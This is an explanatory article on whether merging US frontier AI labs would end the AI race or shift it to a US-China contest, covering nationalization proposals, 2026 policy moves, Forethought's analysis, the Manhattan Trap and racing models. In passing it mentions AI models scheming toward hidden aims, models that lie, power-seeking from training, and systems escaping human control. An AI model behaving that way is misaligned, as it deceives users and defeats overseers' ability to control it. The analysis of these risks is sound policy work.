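# Would merging American AI labs end the race or move it to the international level?

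## What a merger would mean and what racing pressure is

A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies are called frontier labs. Many who work there expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at most of that work. The labs compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and to build these systems first.

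Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, politicians, security researchers and columnists have suggested merging American AI labs, usually under government control. Some want to protect the labs from spies, some want the public to own the profits, and some want the labs to stop racing each other. A merger might end the race, but China also builds advanced AI, so it might instead turn a race between companies into a fiercer one between countries. The answer depends on what "race" means and what exactly would merge.

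### Racing pressure and where it acts

Racing pressure is the incentive to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might get ahead. A lab can also hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals. For example, its investors may want revenue, or its founders may believe that AI will cure diseases and that more people will die with each month of delay. Fast progress alone is therefore poor evidence of racing pressure, and a merger by itself would not remove these other reasons to hurry.

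Most people think of racing pressure at the level of competing firms. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, quoted a former OpenAI researcher on why the company had not done more to keep out Chinese spies. The researcher said that if tighter security let a competitor reach AGI first, the company's leaders would forfeit "all their power and chance at glory." The researcher stressed that this was a guess about other people's motives, but it illustrates how the pressure works. Security work takes time that a competitor might use to pull ahead, so it does not get done.

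Racing pressure between governments has the same structure as pressure between companies, and it appears in the same study. Harris and Harris want any national superintelligence project to test whether its AI systems stay under human control before deciding which capabilities to build. But they add that this must be balanced with "an imperative for speed," citing Chinese investment in AI infrastructure of roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices.

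Racing pressure can also arise between teams inside one project. Two groups under the same director may compete for computing time, budget or credit for a breakthrough, and each may cut corners to beat the other. An engineer in San Francisco can feel pressure at all three levels at once, from a colleague on another team, another lab in the city and a lab in Beijing.

### What a merger could do to the pressure

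A merger could remove racing pressure, relocate it or amplify it. Relocation means that pressure falls at one level, such as between firms, and rises at another, which could be higher (between states) or lower (between teams). The table lists what we would expect to see in each case.

| Effect | Pressure between firms | Pressure elsewhere | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Falls | Stays on its earlier course | Longer testing before release; a larger share of staff and computing power for safety; the project holds back a finished model even with a rival close behind |
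| Relocation to states | Falls | Rises between states | China answers with a bigger budget, more secrecy or a state project of its own; American officials defend deadlines by pointing to Chinese progress |
| Relocation to teams | Falls | Rises inside the project | Teams hide results from each other, duplicate training runs and promise earlier dates to win computing time |
| Amplification | Falls | Rises by more than the fall between firms | Capabilities climb faster than before the merger, and safety gets a smaller share of the effort |

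The United States already competes with China on AI. If a merger ended the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic and left Chinese competition as strong as before, much racing pressure would remain, but the merger would have reduced the total without moving any of it to the international level. Showing that a merger moved the pressure requires evidence that pressure between states rose more than it would have otherwise. Such evidence is hard to find when spending in both countries is growing anyway. It would be harder to find if the merged project were secret, since outsiders now judge the labs' pace largely from release dates and published test results.

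The clearest sign of whether a merged project still felt racing pressure would probably be how it used its lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. While American labs are separate, the best of them may be only weeks ahead of the next. After a merger, the nearest competitor would be a capable developer outside the project, American or foreign, and the lead over it might be months, without any new invention. A project free of racing pressure could spend those months on safety, while one that felt pressure from abroad would try to extend its lead.

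### Forms a merger could take

"Merger" here means placing American frontier AI development under one controlling body, by purchase, compulsion or contract. In practice, the labs have merged if one body decides which models they all train, how fast they train them and when they release them, regardless of who owns the labs.

Full nationalization is the most familiar form of merger. The government takes ownership of the companies, or at least of their frontier divisions, and runs them as public bodies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose splitting each company in two. The part that invents and builds products would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The data centers would become a utility, like water or electricity, with local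 or regional owners and strict rules on what they charge. Unlike most advocates of public ownership, Schneier and Sanders aim directly at the rivalry. They want scientific cooperation to replace "perpetually dueling training runs," and they want the public to set limits on how much computing power training may use.

Schneier and Sanders's plan applies only if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets. It covers only those two companies, and Schneier and Sanders allow for "any remaining private labs" that might hire away the staff. Google and Meta would still be outsiders, along with the Chinese developers that Schneier and Sanders place only a few months behind. Such a nationalization would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from racing each other, but most of the other rivalries would continue.

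Google poses another ownership problem because its frontier lab is part of a company with a search engine, an advertising business and a stock market value in the trillions. Buying all of Google to get the lab looks implausible, and splitting off the lab would separate it from products that depend on it.

A joint venture under government direction would avoid that. The companies would keep their shareholders and ordinary business, and would lend researchers, model designs and data centers to one body whose goals the government set. The venture would end the competition among them only if the agreement barred the parent companies from training frontier models of their own. Otherwise it would be one more competitor, with better funding than the rest.

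The third form is compulsory pooling of computing power. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centers, so a government that controlled their use could decide who trains what without owning any of the companies. Staff and their research ideas would stay with their employers, and those ideas are a large part of what the labs compete over. Teams would also have to queue for computing power, which would give each a strong incentive to argue that its own project was urgent.

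### Contracts and shares are something looser

Governments have many ways to influence companies short of merging them. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) predicted that national security concerns would push Washington to take control of the labs gradually, and much of what has happened since fits that prediction.

Contracts are one way the government can put pressure on AI labs. On February 27, 2026, during a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Duffy called the statement "a power play aimed at destroying the company" in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic accept their terms. Anthropic and OpenAI remained rivals despite this pressure, and a customer that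 can punish one lab and turn to another may well intensify their rivalry.

The government can also gain influence over companies by owning their shares. By April 2026 it was the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. Three days later President Donald Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI firms as well, and said of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months. Under the plan then in discussion,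 OpenAI would donate equity to a public fund that might pay American households a dividend, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Altman, Sanders and Trump all wanted the public to own a stake but disagreed on its size (Hajdari, 2026).

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the Sanders bill as nationalization that would speed up a "corporate-government fusion." The word "nationalization" fits poorly where racing is concerned, because a fund that collects dividends from five competing labs does better when the labs do better and has no particular reason to slow them. The Sanders bill comes closest to nationalization because, unlike Trump's proposal, it would give its fund voting rights and seats on company boards. With enough votes in every large lab, the fund could in principle order them all to slow down at the same time.

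### How the idea reached Washington

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked at an AI conference in Washington whether combining OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and maybe Amazon, would serve "the national security interest of our country." He noted that the United States had one Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, rather than three.

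Warner was musing, and his later proposals took a different direction. The framework he introduced on July 21, 2026, by then as the committee's vice chair, would require government testing of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026) lists "promoting competition and safety" as one of the framework's four priorities, which is close to the opposite of a merger.

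The *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (November 19, 2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, revived the Manhattan Project comparison. The first of its 32 recommendations called on lawmakers to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to AGI and acquire it, as MeriTalk reported. That wording doesn't require any companies to merge, although people often cite it as a call to merge the labs. Its stated purpose is to race, so Congress would have made racing pressure between states official policy if it had followed the recommendation to the letter.

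Five months later, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI published the most detailed study of how such a project might work. They spent 12 months on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They asked whether the government should nationalize the labs outright or hire them under contract, taking up a question that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired, had made famous in a June 2024 essay predicting a state-led project.

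Harris and Harris base their argument mainly on security. They judge that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, so until someone secures the labs "there is no lead for us to lose." On that view, a merger would create a lead by stopping theft, and might relieve some of the pressure to hurry. But they also want the project tied from the start to operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries, and China would probably respond to those. Their design could therefore either reduce or increase the pressure between states, and interviews with American insiders cannot show which effect would be stronger.

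### The position in December 2026

No merger is under way. The government program that borrows most from the language of the Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and places it in a "race for global technology dominance." It sets up a more modest program, in which the Department of Energy is to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents, and apply it to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Companies take part through research partnerships and model-sharing agreements, with rules on who owns the resulting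 inventions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all join while continuing to compete.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, the week after AI executives visited the White House and signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) instead reported that Clayton and Ferguson lead it together. The task force is meant to coordinate federal policy so that America "continues to lead the World," but it controls no lab.

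Altman has not ruled out going further. In March 2026 he said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project." Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* reports the remark with the caveat that Altman may not think this likely.

Outside government, both sides have become more vocal. On October 30, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. He cites a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and he interprets it as permitting any smaller harm. He also cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman argues that people who believe this and keep building AI should not be in charge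 of it.

Adam Thierer argues the contrary in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 8, 2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that both would have officials choose which firms deserve support and which technical approaches go ahead, when only competition can discover what works. He expects damage to innovation, free speech and the country's competitiveness. For the real risks of AI, he prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

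Thierer wants to protect the same rivalry that Schneier and Sanders want to end. Both sides accept that the firms are competing hard, but they disagree about whether the competition does more harm than good and about what a government would do with the labs once it controlled them.

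## The causal arguments on each side

People who expect a merger to end the race and people who expect it to move the race abroad can agree on almost every fact about the labs. They disagree about how fast the merged project would go, how Beijing would respond, and whether an American president could then order a pause. Nobody has yet merged a country's frontier labs, so both sides rely on causal arguments with several steps, which are best judged one step at a time.

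### From one project to a pause

One argument that a merger would end the race is that the labs would no longer compete with each other for customers and investors. If OpenAI spends three extra months testing a model, Anthropic or Google may release first and take its customers, and investors may follow. A merged project could spend the same three months on testing without losing either to an American competitor. It could also pool the computing power that the labs now split among separate and partly duplicate training runs. That should extend its lead over China, which would leave more time to pause for safety work.

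Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would merge into a government-backed effort, perhaps through a joint venture that left them nominally private. He expected AI systems to take over AI research (recursive self-improvement) and make a decade's progress in a year. He feared that competition could push every lab to race through that year. The labs might prefer to use part of their lead to work on safety, but they would have to coordinate to do so.

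In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another part of the series, Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-month lead would leave the United States with "no margin at all for safety." With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months in the middle of the process, or move a large share of its computing power to research on keeping AI systems under control. Once America was clearly going to win, it would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses.

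Aschenbrenner sees the project mainly as a way to win, and thinks that winning by a wide margin would allow less racing. His argument therefore depends on officials choosing to give up part of a lead they have just spent trillions of dollars building. He was "not confident that a government project would be competent" at such decisions, but thought startups would be worse.

Readers who discussed a merger on the forum LessWrong gave a simpler reason to expect a pause, which is that one project is easier to stop than several because fewer people have to agree. If researchers at a merged project caught a model scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), they could study the problem before continuing, without wondering whether a competitor had seen the same thing and carried on anyway.

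Each step in the argument for merging needs different evidence. If a lab cut a safety test short because another American lab was about to release a model, that would support the claim that domestic rivals make labs rush, while a lab that kept rushing with no close American rival would count against it. Part of the gain from pooling can be calculated. For example, if the largest lab already holds half of the combined computing power, a merger can at most double what it has. Nobody can observe in advance whether a merged project would use its lead to slow down, so the closest evidence is what earlier leaders did once they were ahead.

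### Speeding up in order to race less

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine both causal arguments in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). By "western" they mean mostly American. They argue that the size of the American lead is the main influence on how hard the United States races China, since a country far ahead can slow down and still lead. A merger that sped up American AI progress could therefore reduce racing, because the project could go more slowly later, when the systems are most dangerous.

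Some invented figures show how the paradox works and how easily it fails.

| Scenario | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs stay separate | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Merger speeds up the US, China does not react | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| Merger speeds up the US, China speeds up equally | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Merger slows the US, China does not react | 27 months | 30 months | 3 months |

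If China does not react, the project gains six months that it can use for a pause. If China speeds up by the same amount, the merger makes things worse, because the lead stays the same but both countries reach AGI six months sooner, leaving safety researchers six months less to prepare.

Davidson and Hadshar say in a footnote that a bigger lead is more likely to reduce racing if the winner takes everything and if governments act rationally and judge the lead correctly. They suspect that irrationality and misjudgment only add noise. That seems too optimistic, because American officials who want larger budgets have a reason to describe China as close behind, and a government that underestimates its lead will keep racing however long the lead really is. Comparing official estimates of the gap with independent measurements from the same month would show whether the errors are mostly in one direction.

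A merged project might also be slower. Davidson and Hadshar mention bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. A commenter, Xavier_ORourke, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging, code quality and which research to drop. In the commenter's view, a badly run organization with ten times the budget might therefore get less done than a well-run one, and the best of several competing labs would probably make these decisions better than a single project would. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow American AI than to speed it up, though she could imagine changing her mind if the pooled computing power turned out to be very large.

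Historical comparisons did little to settle the point. When one LessWrong reader asked whether centralization had slowed the American nuclear program, another replied that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so it shows what happens when a government starts an effort and is little guide to merging firms already at work. The second reader preferred the example of fusion energy, where many small efforts in the 1960s gave way to a few huge machines and progress was very slow. A third answered that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics all along. Frontier AI is closer to fusion in the 1960s than to the bomb in 1941 because several capable groups are already competing, but a dispute over the history of fusion is weak evidence about AI.

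A slower project would help or hurt depending on what a person wants from the merger. It would give researchers everywhere more time to solve safety problems, but it would also shorten the lead that was supposed to allow a pause. One co-author accepted in the LessWrong discussion that the note had counted slowness only as a drawback, but still did not want bureaucracy that makes a project both slow and less competent.

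### What China would do

The argument that a merger would move the race to the international level depends most on China's response. A merger that Americans regard as defensive could look to Beijing like preparation for dominance, and China might merge its own developers to keep up. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma. Davidson and Hadshar note that China might even centralize faster and more efficiently than the United States, which would shrink the American lead.

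Aschenbrenner answers that China will make an all-out effort anyway. He expects the Communist Party to notice AI when it starts automating software engineering and earning enormous revenue, whatever Washington does about its labs. He thinks China could then compete by stealing American algorithms and building faster. He points out that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If he is right, most of China's effort would happen even without a merger.

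Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and urge the United States to avoid provoking it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* helps to bring about the struggle it forecasts by persuading governments to treat AI as a matter of national survival.

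Both sides could be partly right, since China can react both to advances in AI and to American policy. These come at different times, which could help separate their effects. If China sharply increases spending and secrecy after American announcements in months with no major new model, that supports the view that a merger would move the race to the international level. If the increases follow new models but not announcements, that supports Aschenbrenner's view. Evidence from announcements of anything short of a merger would still be indirect, because Beijing might react little to a task force but strongly to a trillion-dollar national project.

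A LessWrong commenter challenged Davidson and Hadshar on this mechanism, arguing that at any given level of AI capability, China has the same incentive to steal or compete whether one American project reached that level or five did. Davidson replied that the US government's choice to pool everything and build AGI as fast as possible would itself make China try harder. Hadshar added that it would give China more reason to believe that AGI is the one thing that matters and that the United States is out to dominate. The commenter found this plausible but called it more a response to a signal than a rational incentive, and Davidson and Hadshar changed the word "incentive" to "motivation."

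The commenter also pointed out that a government might merge the labs to make AI safe, which would send a different signal. Hadshar agreed that the purpose would matter but thought a safety merger was much less likely, because there was already so much talk of beating China.

The project's purpose also affects whether it would pause. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a government which built a project to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial time, even with a longer lead than before. In one of Aschenbrenner's own scenarios, safety measurements on the next system look ambiguous, and the project's leaders are considering a three-month delay to the next training run when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He tells the story to show why serious people should be in charge, but it is hard to imagine many of them choosing the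 delay. One way to test how strongly a project's purpose affects its willingness to stop would be to check whether past state programs slowed after their original rival fell behind or gave up, or found new reasons to continue.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions that advocates of racing rely on, and argue that those same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

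This argument assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. The advantage would be decisive only if capability jumped too quickly for rivals to match and the new systems could neutralize nuclear weapons. Under these assumptions, a Chinese or Russian leader would see an American project nearing completion as a threat to the state's survival. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and America gains nothing from the race. If they can't, China has a reason to attack the data centers before the project finishes, probably with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

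Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of this dilemma and reject them all. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. Or China might hold off because it still expects to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the two-year lead he wants for safety is also the lead most likely to tempt China to strike. He himself expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. He proposes defending the data centers and offering China a deal once an American victory is clear, but that is also when an attack would look most urgent.

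The same assumptions raise the risk of losing control of the AI. If a system became more powerful than every military within a few months, it would also become too capable for the control methods that engineers had tested on its weaker predecessors. Whoever ran a system that could overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower the rest of the United States.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race between states as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by matching its rival, so a rational state would race if it expected its rival to. Many people instead describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

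The outcome therefore depends on how much each state trusts the other. Under Katzke and Futerman's scores, a state that believes its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. That is why they think an agreement could survive with far from perfect inspections, helped by the largest data centers being visible from space.

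Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Including the risk of war, which the example leaves out, would lower that figure, but the gap between 11% and 90% shows how much depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. Aschenbrenner thinks that cheating on an AI treaty would be too easy and too rewarding, so he would put the required confidence near the top of that range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

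The trap affects only people who believe that AI could give one side a decisive advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, the cases for racing and for attacking are both weaker, and a merger would be less provocative. Military tests of whether AI can find submarines or mobile missile launchers would provide evidence on whether such an advantage is possible. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who wrongly fear a first strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

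### Theft and sabotage

The two causal arguments overlap most on security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. A merger that brought such help would protect the lead, as Harris and Harris argue.

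Another LessWrong commenter illustrated the advantage with made-up odds. Suppose a spy service has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. If it spreads its effort over three projects and has only a 33% chance at each, it has a 70% chance of getting into at least one. The example assumes that the three defenses fail independently and that the spy service needs to break into only one project.

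Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project would be harder to steal from, but think it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. It might also give spies more people to recruit. If three labs had 100 staff each and a national project grew to 1,000, the national project would have more than three times as many potential recruits. Hadshar also expected the government to be able to provide very strong security for two to five separate projects. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive. They apply the same reasoning to sabotage, and suggest that China might blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, to slow a merged project down.

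They also argue that poor security might reduce racing, which few advocates of better security discuss. If China could steal every American advance at once, the United States would gain little from hurrying. They don't recommend poor security, because the same thefts would spread dangerous models widely, and on balance they think a more secure country would race less. Counterintelligence records would be the best evidence on this link, especially the number of serious intrusions at the labs compared with classified programs of similar value, but most of those records are secret.

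### Races to the top

The removal argument assumes that rivalry between labs harms safety. Davidson and Hadshar point out that rivalry can also improve it. A lab that wants to look more responsible than its competitors may publish safety research, look for flaws in its models, and build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. They call these effects "races to the top," and a merger would end them along with harmful racing.

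A commenter on the note compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. The commenter argued that more projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing, and that one bad draw could outweigh several good ones because destruction is easier than defense. Davidson answered that one good lab could make the others safer. It might find a reliable way to control AI and share it, or produce strong experimental evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power, which other labs and regulators would have to respond to. He expected a good lab to matter more than a bad one for the next few years, but thought the bad one might matter more once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

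The commenter doubted that labs would share valuable secrets with competitors and had seen no race to the top so far. In a later exchange, the commenter said that companies had released models that "blatantly lie" and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against his view, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. He had also become more worried about racing. He still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six.

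That falls well short of justifying the present number of labs. It suggests that a partial merger might provide much of the benefit while leaving one competitor to expose the merged lab's mistakes. The relevant evidence is whether customers choose safer models when they can see the difference, and whether labs copy each other's precautions as quickly as their products.

### Forethought's verdict

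Davidson and Hadshar stress that the overall effect is very unclear. Their best guess is that a merger would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power in one project and secondarily because of racing. They think rivalry among American labs would fall, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project could still compete and the government could restrain separate labs through regulation. They expect racing between the United States and China to intensify, with China speeding up and trying harder to steal models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that trading domestic racing for international racing would be a mistake, because the US government can regulate competition between American companies, while nobody has similar control over competition between the two countries.

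They name several ways they could be wrong. If China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the United States merged its labs more efficiently than expected, the American lead would grow and racing would decrease. A merger would also look better if regulating separate labs proved hopeless, or if the government could secure one project but not several. They would also reconsider if someone designed a single project that could not abuse its power. One candidate is a body that only trains the basic models and tests their safety, while competing companies adapt and sell them. They put the risk of AI escaping human control below 10%, so readers who think it likely may weigh the whole question differently. In practice, the choice might be between a good merged project and badly governed separate ones, or a merger might be inevitable, leaving only the question of how to do it well.

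Their prediction about China is a judgment, and they offer no cases of Chinese policy responding to American centralization. Aschenbrenner's confidence that a leader would spend its lead on safety has no better support. The two sides dispute these links:

- American rivals, more than investors or China, are what make the labs hurry.
- Pooled computing power would speed up a merged project by more than bureaucracy would slow it.
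- China would respond to the merger itself, beyond what it would do anyway as AI improved.
- Officials who built a project to beat China would use a longer lead to pause.
- Better security would outweigh a stronger motive for theft and sabotage.
- Competition among American labs does more harm to safety than good.

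## Models of how the number of racers affects safety

Mathematical models can help identify what must be true of the racers for a race with fewer of them to be safer, but they cannot predict how Beijing would react to an American merger. Researchers have built several such models since 2013, and their results differ.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, on the assumption that it will be extremely powerful. The model has five quantities:

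- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability. Each team draws it at random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely.
- µ (the Greek letter mu) measures how much capability matters. When µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins. When µ is small, a team can overtake a better one by cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
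- e is enmity, or how much a team dislikes another team's victory. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, because only the winner deploys an AI.

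Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than another team winning, so it gains d × s × e/µ. It also loses d/n, because the victories it would have had anyway become more dangerous. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(e × n), or full safety if this formula gives more than 1. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

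If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams choose the least safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice depends on D, its margin over the second team. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team could overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − D. Overtaking would be worth about s − D to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety to D/e before the second team has a reason to overtake.

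The paper compares two teams with five, at enmities of 0.5 and 1. When µ is 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Two teams are safer than five in every row, but there are exceptions elsewhere. If µ is so large that everyone already chooses full safety, removing a team changes nothing. And when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is rarely weak. At that enmity, though, extra teams lower the risk only when it is already about 5% or less, which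 is little reassurance to anyone who thinks the race is very dangerous.

Ignorance is the safest condition in every case. Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on enmity and µ. Teams that can see each other's capabilities may feel less pressure to cut corners on safety if the gap between them is wide, and more if it is narrow. In the table, openness is safer than secrecy at enmity 0.5. At enmity 1 they are equally safe, but if µ rises to 2, two teams face a 33% risk with secrecy and 42% with openness.

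### Putting a merger into the model

Armstrong and colleagues say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. They also suggest joint projects as a way to reduce enmity. Joint projects do this best when they include the bitterest rivals, but an American merger would leave out China.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e) affect the risk only through their product. Going from five teams to two therefore lowers the risk only if enmity stays below two and a half times its original level. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 and two teams with an enmity of 1 both face a 50% chance of disaster.

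The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so the 0.4 has to be an average. If American labs mind a Chinese victory more than a victory by another American lab, merging them raises that average by removing the pairs with less enmity, even if nobody becomes more hostile. The average would rise further if the merger convinced Beijing that Washington wants to dominate, as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

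The result can reverse when the teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities also changes. With µ again at 1, five teams that have an enmity of 0.4 and can all see each other's capabilities face a 60% risk. If a merger cuts them to two and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 35%. If the two remaining teams are states that hide their progress, the risk is 52%. If their enmity also rises to 1, the risk is 67%, higher than before the merger.

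People who favor a merger could fairly object that this calculation only reduces the number of teams. It draws the merged project's capability from the same range as everyone else's, although the project would have the combined researchers and computing power of several labs. Under the equation s = D/e, if a merger tripled the lead and doubled enmity, the leader would still choose 50% more safety. This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's case for a national project, and it depends on the lead growing by a larger factor than enmity.

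### When the racers are states

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts that model to two states and adds luck. It introduces a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how strongly a higher score improves a state's odds of winning. At a decisiveness of 0, the score has no effect. At 6, each extra 0.1 of score multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. As decisiveness grows without limit, the race becomes the same as in the 2013 model.

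More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a racer's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes a race safer. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. A secret national project would therefore be safer than a public one only if the AI race is close to winner-takes-all.

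They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviets had four, while the United States had 40. The mistake may explain why the United States hurried at first, but most of its buildup came after it learned the truth, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. A country can also build many missiles without making them unsafe.

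Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending on the bomb was rising toward 0.4% of GDP. That fits the model, although the United States had entered the war in the meantime.

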